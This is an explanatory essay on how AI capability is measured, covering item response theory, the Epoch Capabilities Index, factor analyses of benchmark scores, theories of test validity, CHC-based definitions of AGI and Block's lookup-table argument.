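Here exp(x) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Each question has a difficulty, and someone whose ability equals it has a 50% chance of success. The slope, *a*, controls how quickly the chance changes as ability moves away from that point. If ability is one unit above difficulty and *a* is 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%. If *a* is 2, it is about 88%.

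In this model, ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so an examiner can compare pupils who sat different exams, as long as the exams have enough pupils or questions in common to link them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers have the same problem as the examiner, because old benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) become too easy and developers move on to new ones. The research organization Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it compares to an IQ test. The index treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question, and the formula predicts a model's percentage score on that benchmark.

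*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, and a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

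The method can compare two models that never took the same test by using a third model that took both. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model Q scores 50% and model P scores 73%. By the formula, P must be 10 points more capable than Q, because 0.1 × 10 is 1 and a value of 1 gives 73%. On the second, Q scores 27% and model R scores 50%, so R must also be 10 points more capable than Q. The method therefore gives P and R the same capability.

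Benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. A steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty level more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

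Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and no information about a model's size, developer or release date. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a statistical change that gives each model a range of plausible values. From these ranges, Epoch AI can calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another.

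The test scores do not determine the scale for capability and difficulty. As Ho and colleagues point out, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the predictions depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

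Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI estimated a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. None of these scores measures a model against people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

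Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Their formula fits fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that includes images, while some of Google's did the reverse. An earlier fit of the index gave Astra 166 overall, but *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, reports separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, at 167.

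The choice of benchmarks also weights the results. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes its results count about twice as much, even though the models have answered the same questions.

### Factor analyses of AI models

The ECI assumes a single dimension. Factor analysis allows researchers to check how many dimensions the scores support.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Only one factor passed a standard check that it be larger than those found in random data of the same size. The four benchmarks that represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps did not form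 a separate factor.

Zhu then tried to predict each of those four from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain disappeared with another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well overall. A single number seems to capture most of the differences between these models, though there are signs that additional factors matter.

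Safety benchmarks give a different result. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. How strictly a model refuses requests had a correlation of only 0.01 with a second factor that includes a test of truthfulness. Refusal concerns what a model tends to do more than what it can do, so this is only weak evidence against a general ability. But it does show that AI models' test scores don't always produce a dominant factor.

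Earlier analyses of ability benchmarks mostly agree with Zhu's. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance. The figure was 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains only about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. Even so, Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different fields correlate nearly as strongly (median 0.68) as those from the same field (median 0.79).

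These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Zhu's is a share of the variance the tests have in common, while most of the others are shares of the total variance. They also depend on the choice of tests. All the correlations in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* were positive, but the one between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge, was only 0.04.

The number of factors also depends on the analyst's rules. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a less strict rule than Zhu's for how many to keep. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes an alternative model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, which would show how much each benchmark adds. However, that model requires the general and separate factors to be uncorrelated, and the paper expresses doubt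 that human abilities are organized this way.

### Whether the factor is training scale

A strong general factor can have a mundane cause. If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump, the older ones would do better at everything. The scores would correlate strongly, and the general factor would mostly reflect age.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size plays this role for AI models. Developers have found that performance improves smoothly as they increase a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training), data and computing power. Kearns thinks the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, and that the usual factor model suits people better because they have no such scaling laws. In a simple analysis of a language model leaderboard,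 one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Controlling for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the data are also consistent with no drop.

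Scale therefore seems to explain part of the correlation, but perhaps not all of it. Even a perfect correlation with scale would not show how scale affects scores. More training might increase one general ability that raises every score, or it might improve hundreds of separate skills. Developers also aim at many of the same well-known benchmarks, so a bigger budget could raise all those scores without improving much else. In Kearns's own statistical model, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect scores, and the model allows for measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor, and its estimates predicted results on new benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws alone.

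### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 elements, such as small pieces of knowledge or mental habits. People vary on each element, but we can't predict someone's level on one from their level on another. A test draws on 60 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those elements. A second test draws on its own random 60. On average, 60% of the first test's elements, or 36, will also be in the second. If all the elements vary equally, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, so it is about 36/60, or 0.6. The overlap varies by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests would have a correlation between 0.52 and 0.68.

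A factor analyst who saw only the scores would find a general factor here. If one test draws on 80 elements and another on 50, the average overlap is 40, and the expected correlation is 40 / √(80 × 50), or about 0.63. Spearman's model gives the same correlation if the tests have loadings of 0.89 and 0.71, the square roots of 0.8 and 0.5. A good fit to Spearman's model therefore does not rule out Thomson's.

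Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). In their mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a good memory picks up words quickly, and a large vocabulary then makes stories easier to remember. The model adapts equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Each ability grows towards its own limit, and the other abilities push it higher.

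Suppose there are two abilities, and the final level of each is its own limit plus a third of the other's final level. If the limits are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the final levels is (2 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/9), which is again 0.6.

Spearman's, Thomson's and van der Maas's models can all fit the same correlations, but they imply different results when someone improves a single skill. If tests are related only through *g*, practising the skills specific to one test should not help with the others. In Thomson's model, that practice should help with other tests that use the same elements. In van der Maas's mutualism model, the benefits should spread to other abilities as they develop. Researchers could test these predictions more easily on AI models than on children, by training copies of one model on different material.

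Someone who only wants to predict scores on similar tests may not care which model is right, since a higher factor score predicts higher test scores in all of them. The choice of model matters more for the claim that intelligence is a single quantity. In Thomson's model, the factor score is roughly a count of the useful components a mind has. It summarizes many different things, as a price index summarizes the prices of many goods. A machine could therefore score far above people without having more of a single ability that underlies all the tests.

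### Differences between individuals

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden raised a further problem in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). A factor describes how individuals differ from one another, but there may be no corresponding process within any individual.

Differences between people can follow a different pattern from changes within one person, and typing is a common example. Faster typists usually make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Similarly, one factor could summarize how people differ on mental tests even if each person solves the problems differently.

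A large first factor reflects the variety in a group and does not measure how general any member's intelligence is. If a thousand exact copies of one AI model took a set of tests, their scores would differ only by chance, so a factor analysis would find no general factor, even though each copy would be as capable as the original. Adding a batch of old, weak models would usually produce a strong factor without changing how any of the copies works.

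Maimon and colleagues accept this limit, calling the analogy between testing people and testing AI models "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Borsboom and his co-authors held that anyone who goes further and treats the factor as something a test measures must assume that it exists and causes the differences in scores. Borsboom later built this idea into an account of validity. The cause of score differences could vary between people and machines even if both groups showed an equally strong factor, so a common scale would need evidence of measurement invariance.

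### Why "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning

Even if one ability does lie behind the scores of AI models, we can't use the ECI to say how many times as much of it one model has as another. On the ECI, GPT-5's score of 150 is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. Ho and colleagues originally set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and the two models then scored 2.65 and 1.81, a ratio of 1.46. Neither ratio is more correct, because the choice of zero is arbitrary.

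Epoch AI accepts this and says that absolute ECI values mean nothing by themselves. But it calls the scale linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That makes it an interval scale, like Celsius, but the test scores support the order of the models more strongly than they support equal intervals.

To see why, go back to the item response formula and replace every ability and difficulty with exp(ability) and exp(difficulty). If *A* and *B* are the new values, we can write the chance of success as

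*A*ᵃ / (*A*ᵃ + *B*ᵃ).

This is the same model in different notation, and it makes the same predictions, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The two steps were equal before, and now the second is 2.7 times as large as the first. Other relabellings that keep the order would also work if the formula were changed to match. The equal units come from choosing to write the formula in terms of ability minus difficulty.

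METR, a group that evaluates AI models, uses a more practical unit, time. It measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that this time rises roughly exponentially with capability, and by their fitted formula GPT-5's time is about 22 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Time has a true zero and equal units, but this is the time people need for a task, and nobody has shown that a two-hour task takes twice as much intelligence as a one-hour task.

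### Is ability a quantity at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks that before arguing about units, psychologists should ask whether mental attributes are quantities at all. In *Measurement in Psychology* (1999) and other works, he objects that they assume this and hardly ever test it. An attribute can come in degrees without being a quantity. With lengths, we can say that the difference between one pair of rods equals the difference between another pair, and that differences add up. Michell holds that whether ability has this structure is an empirical question, and that fitting a model that assumes the structure does not answer it.

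The theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, provides a way to test the assumption without first having units. It applies to a table of success rates with people in the rows and questions in the columns. If each rate depends only on a quantity of ability and a quantity of difficulty, the order of the rates must meet certain conditions. The simplest is that someone who does better than another person on one question does better on every question. Stricter conditions concern how ability trades off against difficulty, and these distinguish a quantity from a mere ranking.

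AI models may not meet even the simplest condition. Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on mathematics but behind it on software engineering. If that reversal isn't due to chance, no single ability can fully explain both results, whether that ability is a quantity or only a ranking.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied to Michell in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They conceded much of his case against older methods that simply add up scores. But they argued that item response models explicitly assume that ability is a quantity, and that checking such a model against data tests this hypothesis along with the model's other assumptions. Scientists in other fields also test several hypotheses at once, so in their view psychology is no worse off.

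This answers the charge that nobody tests anything, but a joint test may be too weak. A model can fit well because ability is a quantity, or because its curves are flexible enough to fit an attribute that is only ordered. Michell later pointed out that in the simplest item response model, the distances between people and questions come from random errors, such as slips and lucky guesses. If a test were perfectly precise, everyone would pass every question below their level and fail every question above it, and the results would give only the order of people and questions.

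Psychometricians can answer that some choice of scale is unavoidable and that physicists made one too. People used thermometers long before anyone knew whether equal steps on them represented equal differences in temperature. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on mercury, alcohol or any other substance. But the scale for ability still depends on the tests and on the formula psychometricians chose to relate ability to test scores.

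## Using a theory of abilities that leaves the mechanism open

Factor analysis can show that several tests have something in common, but not what it is. A factor behind a dozen written reasoning tests might be reasoning, or it might be skill at reading long questions. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that choosing between such interpretations requires a theory. The theory has to state how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe, but it does not have to describe the brain. They called this set of relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law.

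An operational definition ties a concept to one procedure. In a network, a concept gets its meaning from all its connections, only some of which need to involve observations. Hempel, who had criticized Bridgman for multiplying concepts, compared theoretical concepts to knots and laws to the threads that connect them.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives a small network for reasoning. It connects reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a logical argument. It also predicts that good reasoners will tend to have good working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly) and that reasoning will be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

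Suppose a psychologist writes a new reasoning test made up of long written puzzles. According to this network, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other reasoning tests, clearly with working memory, and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. If they instead correlate at 0.8 with vocabulary and at only 0.2 with reasoning puzzles made of shapes, the psychologist can conclude that the new test probably measures reading, without knowing how anyone reasons.

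A bad result can also mean that the network is wrong. If the new test correlates with emotional intelligence, perhaps the puzzles require insight into people's feelings, or perhaps the two abilities are related after all. Freiesleben sees no simple way to decide which explanation is right, but he would usually suspect the test first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate their benchmarks. That is reasonable when a theory has a lot of independent support, but a researcher who always blames the test will never find out if the theory is wrong.

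Freiesleben also argues that a single language model scoring very high on reasoning and very low on working memory would conflict with the theory. This seems too strict. A correlation describes a group and allows for exceptions, so one such model is weak evidence against it, though dozens would be a real problem.

### The use someone makes of a score

The psychologist Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, instead treated validity as a question of whether the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, or the use someone makes of it. On this account, a test is never simply valid, because the same score may support one conclusion but not another.

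*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's approach to machine learning. The adapted version has four steps: state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, look for evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Suppose a company wants to use a model's reasoning score to decide whether it can fill in tax forms. One condition is that the model did not see the test questions in training. Another is that models with higher reasoning scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms. The company could check this second condition by giving several models a few hundred old forms with known answers. If the scores predict accuracy on simple forms but not on complicated ones, the company should rely on them only for simple forms.

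The approach is attractive for practical decisions because the company does not need to know what reasoning is or how the model does it. But the claim that a model reasons better than people is a conclusion about reasoning itself, and the four steps do not define reasoning. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network too.

### Why networks might suit language models

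That gap is the main reason Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. Researchers do not agree on what it means for a model to reason or to understand other minds, so he thinks they should settle this before considering uses. He also rejects Borsboom's account as too demanding for language models, because it requires that the ability exist and cause the scores.

Borsboom and his co-authors objected that few psychological terms can get an unambiguous meaning from a network. In the small network above, for example, skill at mental arithmetic might also be related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence, so those two relations do not single out reasoning. Adding more relations would help, and Freiesleben points out that this is easier with models than with people. Psychologists struggle to get the same people to take many different tests, but a researcher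 can run a model on as many benchmarks as the budget allows.

More benchmarks will help only if their results differ. Among the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, those from different fields correlate nearly as strongly as those from the same field. If tests of emotional intelligence follow this pattern, they will correlate with reasoning tests across models, and Freiesleben's network will fail even if every test is well made. Some of that correlation may come from the models' size, as Kearns argued, so researchers would need to separate the effect of size before concluding that the tests or the theory are flawed.

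### The three levels of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Freiesleben suggests starting with the network that psychologists have tested most, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which consists of what they have learned. His student John Horn added more broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores and arranged the abilities he found in three levels. Kevin McGrew later combined Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's.

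*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes McGrew's version, which has three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities. For example, finding the next number in a series tests induction, a narrow ability within fluid reasoning, which is related to *g*.

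This structure predicts that two tests of induction should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a vocabulary test, because they share a narrow and a broad ability as well as *g*. Their correlations with the vocabulary test should still be positive, because all three tests depend on *g*. If induction tests regularly correlated more strongly with tests of hearing than with one another, that would be evidence against the theory.

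The theory leaves open what produces these correlations. *g* could be a single ability, as Spearman thought, or the result of many overlapping elements, as in Thomson's model. Horn did not believe in *g*, yet he and Carroll agreed on most of the broad abilities. Test makers have still found the theory useful, and by the 2000s nearly all the major individually administered intelligence tests followed it. Critics such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argue that a person's scores for the broad abilities often add little information beyond *g*.

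### A score for artificial general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include McGrew, uses CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this in ten domains. It leaves out six of McGrew's 16 abilities, mostly ones that involve the body and the senses, such as touch and smell. It also splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combines processing speed with reaction time.

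Each domain is worth 10 points, which the paper divides among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The paper specifies tasks and gives examples but does not fix a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%. These were the scores in October 2025:

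| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

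AI systems have improved a great deal since these two models were scored, but the definition's website lists scores only for them. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition and also wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) with Laura Hiscott, has given a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The scale was not built to measure superhuman ability. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points in mathematics, so even a model that can solve problems like Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, could not score higher. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions a proposed solution to that problem by an internal OpenAI model.

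A typical adult would score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the abilities tested, which goes well beyond having a college degree. They specified this standard without testing a sample of people to find out how many would reach it.

### What the theory leaves to the scorer

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when a list of abilities comes from an older theory, nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing which tests a favoured system fails. But the theory does not settle how to adapt the tests and weight the results, which the paper treats as separate, later decisions.

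Another scheme based on CHC theory shows how much these decisions matter. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses five domains and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement, so a system that scored zero on those could get no more than 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement because they want to measure the mind, not the machinery attached to it. Psychologists who agreed on every correlation in CHC theory could still disagree about which scheme is better.

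Adding up the points is another choice. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a sum lets great strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new should earn 9 points for speed.

Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages, some of which penalize weaknesses more than others. Suppose a system scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another. The ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 30%, and the harmonic mean is 18%. Fourati averages over the whole range from the ordinary to the harmonic mean. On an early version of GPT-5's profile, with an ordinary average of 58%, the result is 24%. For GPT-4 it is 7%.

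These lower figures depend heavily on how the method treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would raise the mean to about 39%, even though the difference in memory would be too small to notice.

Fourati cites the correlations among human abilities as a reason to penalize imbalance. The correlations mean that people who are strong in one area are usually strong in others, but they don't determine how much a weakness in one area should count against strength in another. That depends on what someone wants the system to do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total score can mislead, so they recommend reporting the full profile of scores.

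Even the profile involves a judgement about mechanism. A language model can often make up for poor long-term storage by keeping a large amount of text in its working memory, or for unreliable recall by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not want testers to mistake them for the missing ability. Their reasons are practical, since holding everything in working memory takes a lot of computation and may fail on work that lasts for weeks. But if a workaround ever did as well as the missing ability on every memory task, a theory concerned only with abilities would give no reason to score it lower.

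### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues stick more consistently to "what the system is able to accomplish". They would measure how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They do not separate short-term from long-term memory, because that division reflects how the human brain stores things. They want testers to record speed but exclude it from their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

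Their list draws on neuroscience and studies of patients with brain damage as well as test scores. Eight of the faculties are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for social ability and instead count understanding other people's mental states as part of on-the-spot reasoning.

Testing has three stages. In the first, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible and come in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. They should also range from easy to very hard for people. The developers should not have access to the questions beforehand, and an independent organization should check the tasks and the results.

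In the second stage, the adults described in the first section, who have at least an upper secondary education, do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because many abilities that matter in real work develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling.

The third stage turns the results into percentiles. If a system does better than 700 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks, it is at the 70th percentile for memory. A percentile uses only the order of the scores, so equal differences in score don't have to represent equal differences in ability. But each faculty covers many tasks, so someone still has to choose weights within each faculty to combine the results before ranking them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an item response model might do better than adding up the results.

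Percentiles also don't distinguish a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample from one that beats them all by a huge margin. Even a good sample may not include the most capable people, so Burnell and colleagues' warning that a result at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny applies here. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty of that maximum is hard to estimate, and one exceptional volunteer could raise it a lot.

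So far the framework has produced more tests than results. When Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026, they also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where existing benchmarks have the largest gaps. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes an entry for the executive functions track. *Gubernaut* (2026) uses the framework's ten faculties more narrowly, to describe what changes in a language-model agent when a component that regulates simulated emotion is switched on. It reports measurements for two of the ten. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile comparing any AI system with a human sample.

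After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

### Human lists and machine abilities

Both lists come from research on people, and they may divide machine abilities in the wrong places. CHC theory treats two abilities as distinct because people's scores on them vary somewhat separately, but scores could vary differently among machines. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues put recognizing letters and understanding a passage in the same domain. Most adults who can follow a difficult article can also spell the words in it. But language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, and Burnell and colleagues observe that some models have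 had trouble with spelling. A gap between comprehension and spelling, which is rare in people, might not show up in a single score for reading and writing.

Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They call their list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it. Some systems already have abilities outside it, such as perceiving distance with laser sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a test for general intelligence has to begin with humans because they are the only existing example of it. That is a good reason to begin with humans, but it doesn't show that mach​ine abilities will divide in the same way as human ones.

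Freiesleben has a better reason for keeping a human theory. When people hear that a model is good at reasoning, they assume it has the other abilities that usually go with reasoning in a person. Testing a model against the human network shows whether those assumptions are correct. If they are wrong, anyone relying on the model needs to know, whatever the explanation.

He also allows that the network for language models may eventually have to differ from the human one. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the network gives "reasoning" its meaning, so the word would then mean something different for machines than for people. A researcher using both networks would need a further argument to claim that a machine has more reasoning ability than a person.

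The way researchers group tasks into abilities, like the choice of weights, affects who comes out ahead only when a system wins on some tasks and loses on others, as GPT-5 would have done. But no grouping can make up for an ability that the tests leave out. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that even a system scoring 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale would fall short of general intelligence, because some of the abilities it lacked would be hard to turn into a benchmark.

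## The case that measurement needs a mechanism

The readings of two barometers in the same town correlate almost perfectly, but neither barometer measures the other. Both measure air pressure, because changes in it move their needles. Some psychologists think the same point applies to mental tests. Scores on a reasoning test could correlate with everything a theory of abilities predicts, and the test would still not measure reasoning if something else produced the scores.

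*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, an intelligence test is invalid if there is no such thing as intelligence, however well its scores predict school marks. It is also invalid if intelligence exists but the scores depend on something else, such as reading speed.

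Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), calls the argument "exceedingly simple" and thinks psychologists lost sight of it by confusing validity with validation. He compares validity to truth, in that a test either has it or lacks it, whether or not anyone has found out. Validation is the work of checking a test, and psychologists gave each way of checking its own name. Asking people what they think of a test became "face validity", and finding out whether it predicts anything interesting became "predictive validity".

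### From causes to mechanisms

Suppose a model scores 90 on a reasoning test and a person scores 70. On the causal account, we can conclude from the scores that the model reasons better only if both have reasoning ability and a difference in that ability caused the gap. Giving them the same test doesn't establish this. The model may have scored higher because it reasons better, because it has read thousands of similar puzzles, or because it can keep the whole text in view while the person forgets the beginning. Good evidence that reasoning ability explains score differences among people would not settle which of these explains the gap between the person and the model.

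So far the argument requires only a cause, and people can establish a cause without knowing how it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. But researchers can test aspirin by giving it to some patients and not others, whereas nobody can make a person or a model slightly more intelligent and leave everything else unchanged. Training a larger model also changes its knowledge, memory and habits. Without a clean experiment, the best alternative may be to trace the steps from the attribute to the answer. Borsboom and his co-authors draw this conclusion for psychology, where they want researchers to focus less on how an attribute relates to other attributes and more on the processes by which it affects the scores.

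### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect behaviour would not show that a system is intelligent. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and argued against a stronger definition, which says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used the word "capacity" so that the definition would still include an intelligent being who was paralysed or preferred to seem stupid.

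Block argues that because a person can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. In some of these, one party's replies are all sensible. A large and clever team with unlimited time could in principle list every such conversation, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

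A very simple machine could use this list to hold a conversation. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth, and so on for the hour. Whatever the person types, the reply is sensible, so the machine has the capacity that the definition requires. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand. If he is right, no capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

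Block supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Each game looks brilliant, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Most people would stop crediting Jones with talent once they knew this, even though his moves would be the same. So Block thinks he is describing our ordinary concept of intelligence rather than inventing a new one.

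Block does not require intelligent beings to work as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, and psychologists then found that their minds ran on different principles, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of process and leaves many others open. He admits that he cannot say much about what the acceptable processes have in common, beyond a certain "richness" that his machine lacks.

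### Whether an impossible machine matters

Nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if it is wrong in any conceivable case. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing never offered a definition. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that they think Turing needed only the claim that in the actual world, where no such table can exist, machines that do well in the test do think.

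This is a strong reply for anyone who wants to measure intelligence. If storage alone cannot produce an hour of open conversation, a system that manages it must be using a method that needs less storage, such as working out replies from general rules. Passing a long, open-ended test is therefore good evidence that a system is not using Block's kind of trick. But a program could get full marks on a short benchmark of 500 fixed questions by looking up each answer, because the questions and answers fit in a small file.

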